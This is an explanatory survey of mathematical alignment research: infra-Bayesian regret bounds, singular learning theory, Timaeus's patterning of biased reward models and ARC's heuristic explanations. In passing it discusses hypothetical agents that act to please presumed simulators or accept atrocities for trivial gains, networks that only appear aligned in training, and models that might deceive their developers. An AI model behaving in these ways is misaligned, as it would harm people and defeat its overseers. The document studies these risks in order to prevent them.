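In the betting game, the best guarantee is $0.50 a bit. A learner that abstains for the first 100 bits and then applies the rule perfectly has a regret of $50, however long it plays. A regret bound is a proof that regret after $T$ rounds stays below some function of $T$, whichever hypothesis in the learner's class is true. If the bound is $\sqrt{T}$, the learner falls short of the guarantee by an average of at most 0.1 a round over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000. If the bound grows in proportion to $T$, the average shortfall may never shrink.

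Several hypotheses can be true at once, since one may be a more detailed version of another. A learner with low regret has to do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis allows. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that even bits are 0 and each odd bit has at least a 90% chance of being 1. If this is true, the learner can expect $0.70 from a bet on each odd bit, so it must average about $0.85 a bit to have low regret.

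Regret bounds don't cover traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. Suppose that in one possible world the left button leads to permanent bliss and the right button to permanent misery, and in another the effects are reversed. No learner can have low regret in both worlds, because it has to press a button before it can learn which world it is in. This is a serious gap in a theory meant for alignment, since the outcome that alignment researchers most fear is irreversible. Kosoy lists traps as an open problem and suggests ways to tackle it. An agent might begin with a few actions that people know to be safe and use them to discover others. Or it might learn by running programs, most of which do no lasting harm, before it acts on the world.

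### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most general theorem so far is in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025). It covers an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, makes an observation and works out its reward. Each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of distributions over observations. (A set is convex if any weighted average of its members is also a member.) One example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements fairly well, but the robot can only put limits on what the people in the house might do, and they may react to what it did yesterday.

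Their algorithm forms its beliefs through a simulated betting market, much as Garrabrant's logical induction does. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are inconsistent with it. One extra bettor, a pessimist, makes money when the agent receives less reward than the market predicted. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can then profit forever, so the predictions can't stay inaccurate or too optimistic for long.

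Appel and Kosoy use this algorithm to show, roughly, which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows like a power of $T$ smaller than $T$ itself. They also improve on earlier bounds in two special cases. In the first, the agent plays $T$ episodes in an environment with finitely many states and actions, where an adversary partly controls what happens next. Their bound grows like $\sqrt{T}$, while the best earlier one grew like $T^{2/3}$. In the second, the agent makes repeated choices with a linear structure, and their bound grows linearly with the number of dimensions instead of quadratically.

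The theorem assumes that at least one hypothesis in the class is true, but this is much weaker than the usual assumption because the hypothesis may leave most of the world undescribed. The larger problem is that the algorithm for the first case is, by Appel and Kosoy's own account, not computationally efficient. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm with similar regret exists.

Prediction without any decisions is the subject of Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*. The learner sees a situation $x$ and predicts a set $\alpha$ of possible outcomes. If $h^*$ is the true rule and $y$ is what happens, the prediction is correct when

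$$y \in \alpha \subseteq h^*(x).$$

The learner can therefore make a mistake by leaving out what happens or by including something the rule forbids. For the bit sequence, the right prediction is {0} before each even bit and {0, 1} before each odd bit. A more practical example is a car, whose next position depends partly on physics and partly on the driver. The learner should work out what the physics allows without guessing what the driver wants.

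Kosoy proves that, for any class of rules, the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes over $N$ predictions is constant, proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ or proportional to $N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Allowing ambiguous rules can lead to more mistakes, because a rule that permits almost everything is hard to refute. A good learner never makes more than 9 mistakes with 1,000 candidate rules that each allow a single outcome, but it may make as many as 999 if the rules are ambiguous. The theorem assumes that the true rule is in the class, the number of possible outcomes is finite and there is no noise.

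Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, a team outside Kosoy's group, published the first working infra-Bayesian agent in 2026, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their most informative experiment, the agent chooses between two slot machines, which pay out 30% and 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the machine that pays more often also has a small chance of making the player lose 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

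| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safety, but no better than one that rightly expected danger. When most worlds were safe, its caution led to about 100 times as much regret as the Bayesian agent had. So the experiment shows the value of caution more clearly than the value of infra-Bayesianism, since designers can also make a Bayesian agent cautious by giving it a pessimistic prior.

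Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1. Their agent correctly left the $1 whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, and they report that it also chose optimally in two other games with predictors. But they had told the agent exactly how all three games worked, so it had nothing to learn. Kosoy has also pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learners succeed at Newcomb's problem if they play it repeatedly. She says they fail at some other games of this kind, in which an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward under a mild condition.

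This work is still very far from the AI systems that companies now sell. The 2026 agent handles a small number of hypotheses and outcomes, and its environments have no states that change over time. Aryal and colleagues say that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to $T$, so their agent lacks the guarantee that the theory was designed to provide. The 2025 theorems do give such guarantees, but nobody has applied them to a large neural network. Kosoy thinks that deep learning may already approximate the kind of learner her theory needs. She has not made that connection a priority, partly because many academics already work on the theory of deep learning and partly because a breakthrough might help people build more powerful AI.

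### Where is the agent?

AIXI prefers simple explanations of its own observations, which can be quite different from the simple explanations of the universe that scientists prefer. The laws of physics may fit on a page, but a description of what one robot's camera records also has to specify where in the universe the robot is. The extra length makes the true explanation slow to learn and biases AIXI towards believing that it occupies some special place that is easy to describe. Paul Christiano has argued that such an agent might conclude that it lives in a simulation and act to please whoever runs it.

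Kosoy calls this problem Cartesian privilege, and infra-Bayesian physicalism is her attempt to solve it. Its hypotheses describe the universe from the outside. Each covers both the physical world and the results of computations, because an agent with limited time is uncertain about mathematics as well as physics. The theory defines which computations a universe is running. An agent can therefore locate itself by finding where the universe runs the agent's program, without assuming that its location is special.

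The same definition gives the agent something to value. AIXI's goals concern only its own observations, but people care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria. A physicalist agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs, which would include a person's thoughts. If the agent learns that people consist of atoms, its goals keep their meaning because the same computations are still running. Kosoy hopes to build an alignment method called Physicalist Superimitation on this idea. An AI would treat its user as an agent, learn the user's values and act on them.

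Matolcsi found these questions the most interesting in the programme but considered the theory "a failed framework". His main reason was that the theory mathematically implies the monotonicity principle, under which no computation can have a negative value. If eating an ice cream has a small positive value and torture can't have a negative one, the agent will torture people for eons in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy agreed the problem was serious. Her best answer at the time was that the available universe is probably finite, so an agent that fills part of it with suffering can't fill that part with something good.

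That isn't very reassuring, because, as Matolcsi pointed out, the agent might still enslave everyone on Earth for a while in order to colonise space slightly sooner. Kosoy replied that her arguments might well be wrong, and that working out the mathematics was a better way to find out than informal philosophy. This is a reasonable defence of the research, though not of the theory as it stood. Arb Research's 2025 list of the programme's output includes a "non-monotonic" version by Marcus Ogren, so people in the programme evidently think they need to answer the objection.

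### Would the guarantees be enough?

Matolcsi also showed that a learner with low infra-Bayesian regret can still behave foolishly. In a version of his example, an agent loses one point whenever it touches a hot stove and three points whenever the next bit is 1, though it can't influence the bits. Its policy is to touch the stove for as long as the bits alternate between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses only limit the chance of a 1 in each round.

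In Matolcsi's example, a hostile environment would need full control of the bits to produce the alternating pattern reliably. With that control, it could instead make every bit 1, and the agent would lose 3 points a round. If it alternates the bits so that the agent touches the stove, the agent loses only 2.5. The foolish policy therefore barely affects the worst case, and the agent's regret is low under every hypothesis. But if the environment is not hostile and the bits simply alternate, the agent touches the stove forever.

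Richer hypotheses help even if they are incomplete. Suppose the bits are 1 except at positions divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25, which makes about 61% of them 1. The agent can't represent this pattern, but it has the hypothesis that every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0. Under that hypothesis, it can lose at most 2 points a round from the bits alone. If the square pattern led it to the stove, it would lose about 2.8, so a low-regret agent can't have this weakness. The agent needs hypotheses that account for *most* of its good luck, and Matolcsi saw no clear way to say how many hypotheses that would take in the real world.

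One answer in the discussion of his post was that an agent with rich enough hypotheses should keep exploring, because touching the stove might help in some way, and that an agent with a perfect model would never be surprised. But this justifies touching the stove only occasionally.

His more general complaint was that infra-Bayesianism had many definitions but few results that were known to be false for AIXI or hadn't been proved for it. He found this understandable because basically two people had worked on it for a few years, and he reported that Kosoy agreed there was no strong evidence yet that the framework would be especially fruitful. The 2025 regret bounds partly address this complaint, since they apply to learners in worlds the learners can't fully describe and improve on what other researchers had proved. They don't address his doubts about traps or about hypotheses rich enough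 for the real world.

Matolcsi also doubted that any theory of ideal agents would help. The argument for such theories is that powerful systems approximate ideal agents. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, by studying its neurons, but one can prove that a perfect player avoids a simple checkmate and expect AlphaZero to do the same. Matolcsi replied that Napoleon had goals and pursued them, but a better theory of rational choice would not have helped the British generals predict his movements or his schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful. Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AI systems to be similarly messy.

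Kosoy thinks that understanding the ideal will still give useful insights into systems that approximate it. The chess example supports her only where a system is close to perfect at a task with clear rules. But her plan doesn't depend entirely on explaining today's networks. As Matolcsi understood it, a big part of the plan is for people to deliberately build the first transformative AI on principles they understand. He thought developers would first build it with methods nobody understands, and progress since 2023 has made that more likely.

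### Who does the work

Kosoy is at the Technion, an Israeli university, and runs the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) with Appel. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, she reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year and asked for money to hire a third researcher for about a year. The appeal raised nothing.

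That money came from the British research funder ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, MIRI and a donor lottery run by Effective Ventures. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy directly rather than through CORAL. For 2025, Arb Research also lists the UK government's AI Security Institute and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving as funders.

In the appeal, Kosoy names three areas CORAL is concentrating on. One is games among several learners, each too complex for the others to model. Another is agents that learn by running programs. The third, which she calls compositional learning theory, is about how a learner can exploit the fact that the world is made of parts. She thinks it may explain why deep learning works as well as it does on data it has not seen, or lead to competitive algorithms with stronger guarantees.

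## What does singular learning theory say about how networks learn?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a Bayesian theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded this branch of statistics. Like Kosoy, the alignment researchers who use SLT want a mathematical theory of learning, but they apply it to networks that developers already train. SLT's main prediction is that a learner with little data favours solutions that are simple in a particular sense, and switches to a more complex one when the data justify it.

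### What makes a model singular

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In some models, such as a line $y = ax + b$, every setting of the parameters gives different predictions. This isn't true of a tiny network that computes $a\tanh(bx)$, where tanh is a standard S-shaped function. If $a = 0$, the output is zero whatever $b$ is, so the data cannot determine $b$.

A model is singular if, at some parameter settings, a small change to the parameters in some direction has no first-order effect on the predictions. Lau and colleagues note in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) that most models in machine learning are singular. Large networks have many such directions, because some neurons may do nothing and scaling one set of parameters up and another down often leaves the output unchanged.

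SLT measures the complexity of a solution by the volume of nearby parameter settings that do almost as well. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$, and its loss (its error on the data) is $w^2$. The settings with a loss of at most $\epsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so their volume, which here is just a length, is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$ instead, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. The exponent of $\epsilon$, 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, is called the learning coefficient and written $\lambda$. When $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the two intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 long. If $\epsilon$ becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first interval shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10.

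Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give the general theorem. For any smooth enough loss, the volume of parameters within $\epsilon$ of the best loss behaves like

$$V(\epsilon) \sim c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

as $\epsilon$ gets small, where $\lambda$ is a rational number and $m$ is a whole number that matters much less. If the data pin down all $d$ parameters in the ordinary way, $\lambda = d/2$. A direction that has no effect adds nothing. With two parameters and a loss of $(uv)^2$, $\lambda$ is 1/2 rather than 1, because the loss stays low whenever either parameter is near zero. Each halving of the tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of about $2^\lambda$, so specifying the parameters that precisely takes about $\lambda$ more bits. A low coefficient therefore means a solution that is cheap to describe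 in terms of that model's parameters.

### When a more complex solution wins

A Bayesian learner spreads its probability over all the parameter settings. After $n$ data points, the probability it gives to a region of them is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$. Watanabe proved that, to leading order,

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss per data point of the best solution in the region. Physicists call a quantity like $F_n$ a free energy, and the learner prefers regions where it is low. The first term penalises a bad fit and the second penalises complexity. The penalty for a bad fit grows much faster with the amount of data.

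Suppose solution B's loss is 0.001 lower than solution A's, but its learning coefficient is 5 higher. The learner favors B once $0.001n$ exceeds $5\log n$, at about 54,500 data points.

| Data points | B's advantage in fit | B's penalty for complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 46.1 | More than $10^{15}$ to 1 for A |
| 50,000 | 50.0 | 54.1 | About 60 to 1 for A |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | Even |
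| 60,000 | 60.0 | 55.0 | About 150 to 1 for B |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 57.6 | More than $10^{18}$ to 1 for B |

The formula leaves out smaller terms that could move these figures somewhat. But the learner still switches from A to B within a fairly narrow range, even though only the amount of data changes. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Networks may sometimes acquire an ability suddenly in training for the same reason, because the advantage of a better solution has just begun to outweigh its added complexity.

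That explanation is about Bayesian learning, but developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which works from small random batches of data and keeps only one setting of the parameters at a time. SGD might never reach a region that a Bayesian learner would favour. The formula also uses the number of data points, whereas a training run is measured in steps. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has led much of the work applying SLT to alignment, grants that connecting the two takes some hand-waving.

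*Almost Bayesian*, by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, treats SGD late in training as something like a fluid spreading through porous rock. If SGD settles into a steady distribution near a solution, that distribution is roughly Bayesian, adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each set of weights. The result covers a plain form of SGD with reasonable settings, so it only partly closes the gap between SGD and Bayesian sampling. Critics of SLT disagree about how much this gap matters. Joar Skalse thinks SGD behaves quite like Bayesian sampling in practice. Dmitry Vaintrob thinks the difference is much more important than many people realise, and says that without it one can't explain why networks learning simple arithmetic sometimes memorise the answers when a general method is available.

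### Estimating the learning coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume around a solution in a large network directly, because it has far too many dimensions. Lau and colleagues introduced a *local* learning coefficient, which describes the surroundings of one trained network, and a way to estimate it:

1. Start from the trained parameters $w^*$.
2. Take many small steps that follow the gradient but include random noise, with a pull back towards $w^*$.
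3. Average the loss over the places visited, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$, a number that sets how strongly the steps favour low loss.

In symbols, $\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\langle L(w)\rangle - L(w^*)\big)$. In the one-parameter examples, if $n\beta$ is 10,000, the average loss of the sampled settings is 0.00005 when the loss is $w^2$ and 0.000025 when it is $w^4$. Multiplying by 10,000 gives the correct coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4.

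Lau and colleagues tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which mathematicians know the exact answer. Most other networks have no known answer to check the estimate against. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits on the coefficient for networks that are tiny by modern standards. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes an approach that needs less computation and estimates the volume itself from a small number of samples.

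### Stages in small transformers

The first experiments on language models looked for phase transitions. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues tracked the estimated coefficient while training small transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. They studied in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in a text. According to Carroll, a co-author, this ability emerges in discrete stages that researchers can find from the local geometry of the loss without knowing what to look for.

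The stages corresponded to patterns in the data, among the simplest of which are common pairs of words. A later pattern is induction, which means continuing a phrase as it went before. For example, a model that has read "Ada Lovelace" predicts "Lovelace" the next time it sees "Ada". Some boundaries between stages were visible in the coefficient but not in the loss. In a follow-up, the group estimated a separate coefficient for each attention head, a component that moves information between words. They saw heads take on different roles, such as matching brackets, and specialise in code or ordinary language.

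In 2025, Carroll and colleagues tested the trade-off in the free energy formula more directly by training transformers on linear regression problems, where the model sees some examples in its prompt and has to predict the next value. A model can memorise the problems in its training set or learn a general method that also works on new ones. Memorising fits the training data better, but the estimated coefficient of the memorising solution rises with the number of training problems. The transformers memorised the problems when there were few and learned the general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorisation, much as the learner above replaces A with B.

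This is good evidence that the trade-off exists in small networks. It also shows that the simple solution is not always the final one, because further training removed the general method the networks had learned.

### Tracing behaviour back to data

Since 2025, most of the work has moved from finding stages to identifying which training data produce which behaviour. The standard tool, the influence function, estimates how a model would change if one training example had more weight. It requires inverting the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, but a singular model's Hessian has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inversion by sampling many networks near the trained one and measuring what varies together across them. The method matches the best classical influence functions and scales better to larger models.

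Susceptibilities are a closely related measure. Let $\phi$ be anything one can measure about a network, $\ell$ its loss on a single training example, and $L$ its average loss on the data. The susceptibility is

$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell - L\right],$$

where the covariance is taken over the sampled networks. Suppose that the networks that do unusually badly on one training example also tend to do badly on a benchmark. Then giving that example more weight in training should improve the benchmark score.

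In 2025 Garrett Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to identify the components responsible for induction in a transformer with 3 million parameters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied them to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. It measured how the model's attention heads responded to 780,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in context, and found 510 clusters of tokens that produced similar responses. For example, the model treated a full stop inside a number differently from one at the end of a sentence. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a more common interpretability tool, had found in the larger Pythia-70M. Tokens in the same cluster also produced similar responses in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is a weaker result than finding clusters in those models from scratch, since a new search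 might find quite different ones.

If susceptibilities show how the data affect the model, researchers can run the calculation backwards to work out how to reweight the data to produce a desired change in the model. Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* (2026) introduces this method in small transformers, where reweighting the data sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit and determined which of two algorithms a model learned.

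In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) then tried it on reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. Reward models score possible answers according to what people seem to prefer, and they tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, even wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They then calculated a weight for each training example, aiming to make the model worse where style points to the correct answer and better where style points to the wrong one, and trained it again with those weights. They also tried setting separate targets for subjects such as code and mathematics.

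| Accuracy (%) | Original | Simple target | Finer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style favours the right answer | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Style favours the wrong answer | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| A different benchmark (RewardBench 2) | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the simple target, the gap between the easiest and hardest cases fell from 45 points to 17. On the hardest cases, the original model did worse than chance and the new one did better than chance. But the reweighting didn't make the model better overall, because it gained 14.2 points where style misleads and lost 14.0 where style helps. Wang and colleagues also used the same benchmark to set the target and to measure the gains. On the other benchmark, accuracy fell slightly with the simple target and by 4.3 points with the finer one. The closest published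 alternative, which edits the model rather than its data, gained at most 13.2 points on the hardest cases, in a different model.

More distinctively, the weights are attached to particular examples, so people can read them. The simple target made the model worse at judging harmless requests that it should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small class of training examples and confirmed this by removing them. The weights also worked without recalculation in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a Llama model. This suggests they reflect something about the data and not just one network.

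### Do the methods work on models with billions of parameters?

Timaeus, the main organisation working on SLT and alignment, said in its review of 2024 that it had scaled its key techniques to models with billions of parameters. Later publications support this if it means that the techniques run and give useful results at that size. Urdshals and colleagues estimated learning coefficients for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the reward model is larger. According to Timaeus, a few hundred samples often give consistent estimates even for large models.

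Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true coefficients of large transformers, so even consistent estimates could be wrong. They used compression as an independent check. If a solution has a low coefficient, many nearby parameter settings work equally well, so storing its parameters less precisely should do little harm. They found that models with higher estimated coefficients were harder to compress. For one common method, which rounds the parameters to fewer digits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. The estimates therefore probably track something real, though this doesn't show that they equal the quantity in Watanabe's theorem.

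Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, carried out a stricter test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, predicts the closing bracket in a nested string such as "( [ ] )". They first identified the 26 components this prediction depends on, without using SLT, by interfering with the network and observing which changes disrupted the prediction. They then compared the results with the geometry around all 144 components at 154 points in training.

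Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampling method, under standard settings, moved each parameter by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the region around the trained network. When they strengthened the pull back towards the starting point enough to prevent this, the samples carried almost no information about the loss. They therefore kept only samples that left the predictions nearly unchanged.

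With this restriction, ranking the final model's components by the estimated coefficient gave a similar order to ranking them by importance, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean identical rankings). But the correlation fell to 0.16 when they used brackets in natural text instead of artificial strings. They had not identified the circuit on natural text, so the drop may partly reflect a change in which components matter. Still, the coefficient is likely to work unevenly as a way to find important parts of a large model.

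### The case that SLT helps alignment

Developers mostly align models by choosing training data and feedback, then testing how the model behaves. But two networks that behave identically in every test can behave differently elsewhere, because they use different methods to reach the same answers. Timaeus hopes to explain the steps between data and behaviour. The data and the network's design determine the shape of the loss. That shape and the training method determine how learning proceeds, and so which internal algorithms the network ends up with. Those algorithms determine what the network does in situations that nobody tested.

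Researchers could use such a theory to examine a trained model or to decide what to train it on. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares the present to the early days of steam engines, when people needed a scientific understanding of the engines to prevent disasters. Timaeus has also proposed more immediate uses. With the UK AI Security Institute, it planned to distinguish models that pass a test because they memorised the answers from those that have a general ability, and to study how far a thief could compress a stolen model.

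The argument depends on whether researchers can connect the geometry to behaviour that matters. Style bias is a reasonable place to start, and Wang and colleagues argue that people who can't control something so trivial have little reason to expect to control more important behaviour. But patterning needs a measurable target, and while a benchmark can easily measure style bias, nobody has one for whether a very capable model would deceive its developers.

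SLT also doesn't imply that aligned solutions have low learning coefficients. If appearing aligned in training is simpler for a network than being aligned, a preference for simple solutions makes alignment harder. SLT could still help researchers find out which is simpler, but they would need to understand much better how the coefficient relates to a model's goals.

### Does SLT explain why networks generalise?

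Skalse, who had worked on the theory of neural networks, published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* in November 2023. It mainly disputes the claim that SLT explains why networks do well on data they haven't seen. If you fit a polynomial with 500,000 coefficients to 50,000 data points, you should expect very poor predictions between the points. But a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits generally recognises new ones. Some people thought SLT had solved this puzzle. On their account, networks settle on solutions with low learning coefficients, and these solutions generalise because they are simple.

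Skalse objected to the step from a low coefficient to a simple function. The coefficient depends on how a model's parameters produce its functions, and one can build a model in which complicated functions have the most room. His example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials up to the fourth power:

$$f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3 x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6 x^2 + \theta_7\cdots\theta_{10}\, x^3 + \theta_{11}\cdots\theta_{15}\, x^4.$$

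He argued that it would favor $x^4$ over simpler functions because many different values of the last five parameters give the same product.

The example doesn't quite support the objection, because each of the polynomial's five coefficients adds 1/2 to $\lambda$ whatever its correct value is, so every candidate function gets 5/2. But the objection still holds, and better examples are easy to build. Take the one-parameter model $f(x) = x^2 + (1 + w^3)x$. At $w = 0$ it gives $x^2 + x$, the loss near that point rises like $w^6$, and $\lambda$ is 1/6. At $w = -1$ it gives the simpler function $x^2$, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. The more complicated function has the lower $\lambda$, which means that more parameter values come close to it.

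Murfet replied that SLT is about the learning coefficient, which is different from a function's simplicity in the abstract. He also distinguished the question of how a model with more parameters than data could *ever* generalise, which he thinks SLT comes close to answering, from the question of why neural networks in particular *do* generalise on real data. He agreed that SLT does not answer that last question, and that some of the writing about SLT had led people to think it did.

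He thinks SLT still makes the second question more precise. In Watanabe's theory the expected error on new data is roughly

$$G_n = L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the loss of the solution and $\nu$ is a second quantity that the theory defines. So one has to explain why networks trained on real data have low values of all three. Skalse accepted that this was relevant but preferred to study why a network's design makes most parameter settings produce simple functions. If one has to assume that anyway, he argued, SLT's machinery is unnecessary. Vaintrob, who joined the discussion, thought that following Skalse's own approach carefully would lead to something very like the learning coefficient.

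Skalse was right about the main point, and he and Murfet ended up disagreeing mainly about which research looked most promising. Both thought SLT might explain sudden changes in training. Skalse's criticism does little to undermine the later experiments, since researchers can measure a trained network's coefficient, or find out which data shaped the network, without knowing why networks generalise.

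### Are singularities the right explanation?

Vaintrob likes the experiments but thinks SLT is often the wrong explanation for them. Watanabe's theorem describes what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. Vaintrob argues that real networks have too many parameters for any realistic amount of data to come close to that limit.

Suppose, for example, that the loss is $w^4 + 0.0001w^2$. The first term is larger when $|w|$ is above 0.01, and the second is larger closer to zero. At $w = 0.01$, each term is one hundred-millionth. Since $n$ data points can distinguish losses that differ by about $1/n$, a learner with far fewer than 100 million data points will behave as if $\lambda$ were 1/4. With unlimited data, $\lambda$ is 1/2. The useful value is 1/4, but the theorem gives 1/2 because of the tiny second term.

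In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob gives the example of a network with 256 parameters that learns to output zero for every input. He calculates that its measured coefficient would reach the theorem's value only with more data points than would fit in the visible universe. With less data, the coefficient should grow roughly like $(\log n)^2$ instead of staying constant, and his sampling experiment matched this prediction.

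Vaintrob took the theorem's value to be 64. A reader of *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* pointed out that it was much lower, and Watanabe emailed Vaintrob to say the same. Vaintrob accepted the correction but thought the basic problem remained. That seems plausible, although the correction must reduce the amount of data required. If the coefficient grows like $(\log n)^2$, it reaches a limit one-tenth as high when $\log n$ is about a third as large. A requirement of $10^{80}$ data points would then fall to about $10^{25}$, still far more than anyone has.

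His other examples have more structure. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he discusses networks that learn modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. A different theory, borrowed from the physics of large systems, correctly predicts their free energy. Watanabe's theorem requires $\lambda$ to be rational, but the number this theory gives in its place is irrational. He also argues that SLT's predictions need a clear gap between the directions that matter and those that don't, and that the matrices inside real models have no such gap.

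The study of Pythia-1B supports him on this. Ji and colleagues found no gap in the curvature around the network's components, and the estimated coefficient kept growing as they increased the precision. Within the region where predictions stayed the same, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the next correction was typically about 0.03% of it. SLT's distinctive claim is that ordinary curvature is not enough to describe a network. In this study it was nearly enough, though the study tested only one model on one artificial task.

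One reader suggested that a paper by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet had already addressed Vaintrob's concern, because it examines how the estimate depends on which patterns in the data matter. Vaintrob admired the paper but replied that it was still about pure geometry. He expects singularities to matter in parts of real networks, once researchers have accounted for larger, less interesting effects.

He would keep the measurements and describe them in terms from physics, as free energies and susceptibilities. Researchers at Timaeus already do this to some extent, and neither Bayesian influence functions nor patterning requires the network to be near the limit in Watanabe's theorem. But if Vaintrob is right, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the methods will keep working on larger models. People would have to trust them, as they do other interpretability tools, because they have worked so far.

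### Timaeus from 2023 to 2026

Timaeus launched in October 2023 with four people and $142,000 that it raised mainly from individual donors through Manifund. Hoogland became its executive director and Murfet its research director. Timaeus began with developmental interpretability, which means understanding a network by studying how its structure forms during training, as a biologist might study an embryo. The founders hoped that detecting phase transitions would let developers notice dangerous abilities or values as they formed.

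They also published what they considered the strongest objection to the plan, which was that nobody knew how common phase transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment. A commenter added that people often used the term for any sudden drop in a loss curve, but such a drop doesn't show what has changed inside the network. In a progress update in early 2024, Timaeus wrote that its main uncertainties had included whether anyone could estimate SLT's central quantities at a useful scale and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models.

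By early 2025 it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. It planned to apply its methods to models with tens or possibly hundreds of billions of parameters, and hoped to show safety improvements in leading models within 6 to 12 months. The published work has not reached either goal. The largest model for which Wang and colleagues calculated patterning weights has 9 billion parameters, and they tested the approach on reward models, not on a leading chatbot.

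When Timaeus advertised jobs in January 2026, phase transitions were no longer prominent. It listed two research areas, reading a model's structure with susceptibilities and controlling that structure with patterning, and named biased reward models as a problem the work could address in the near term. The jobs were contracts tied to grants lasting six months to a year, and Timaeus could not promise to extend them. *Patterning in Practice* reported results on biased reward models in September, by which time Murfet and his co-authors had moved to Resolution.

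## Which other theory programmes continued?

Timaeus studies a trained network by sampling other networks near it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, want to work out a network's behaviour from its weights without running it. To do this they would need what they call a heuristic explanation, an account of the network's structure in a formal language that an algorithm can use. The explanation might be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people.

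### Predicting a network without running it

The usual way to estimate how often a model does something dangerous is to run it on many inputs and count. A million samples will probably miss an event that happens once in a billion. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which knowing the detector's structure helps. The detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds one time in a million. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each one's probability from about a million samples and multiply the results to get $10^{-18}$. Counting catastrophes instead would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

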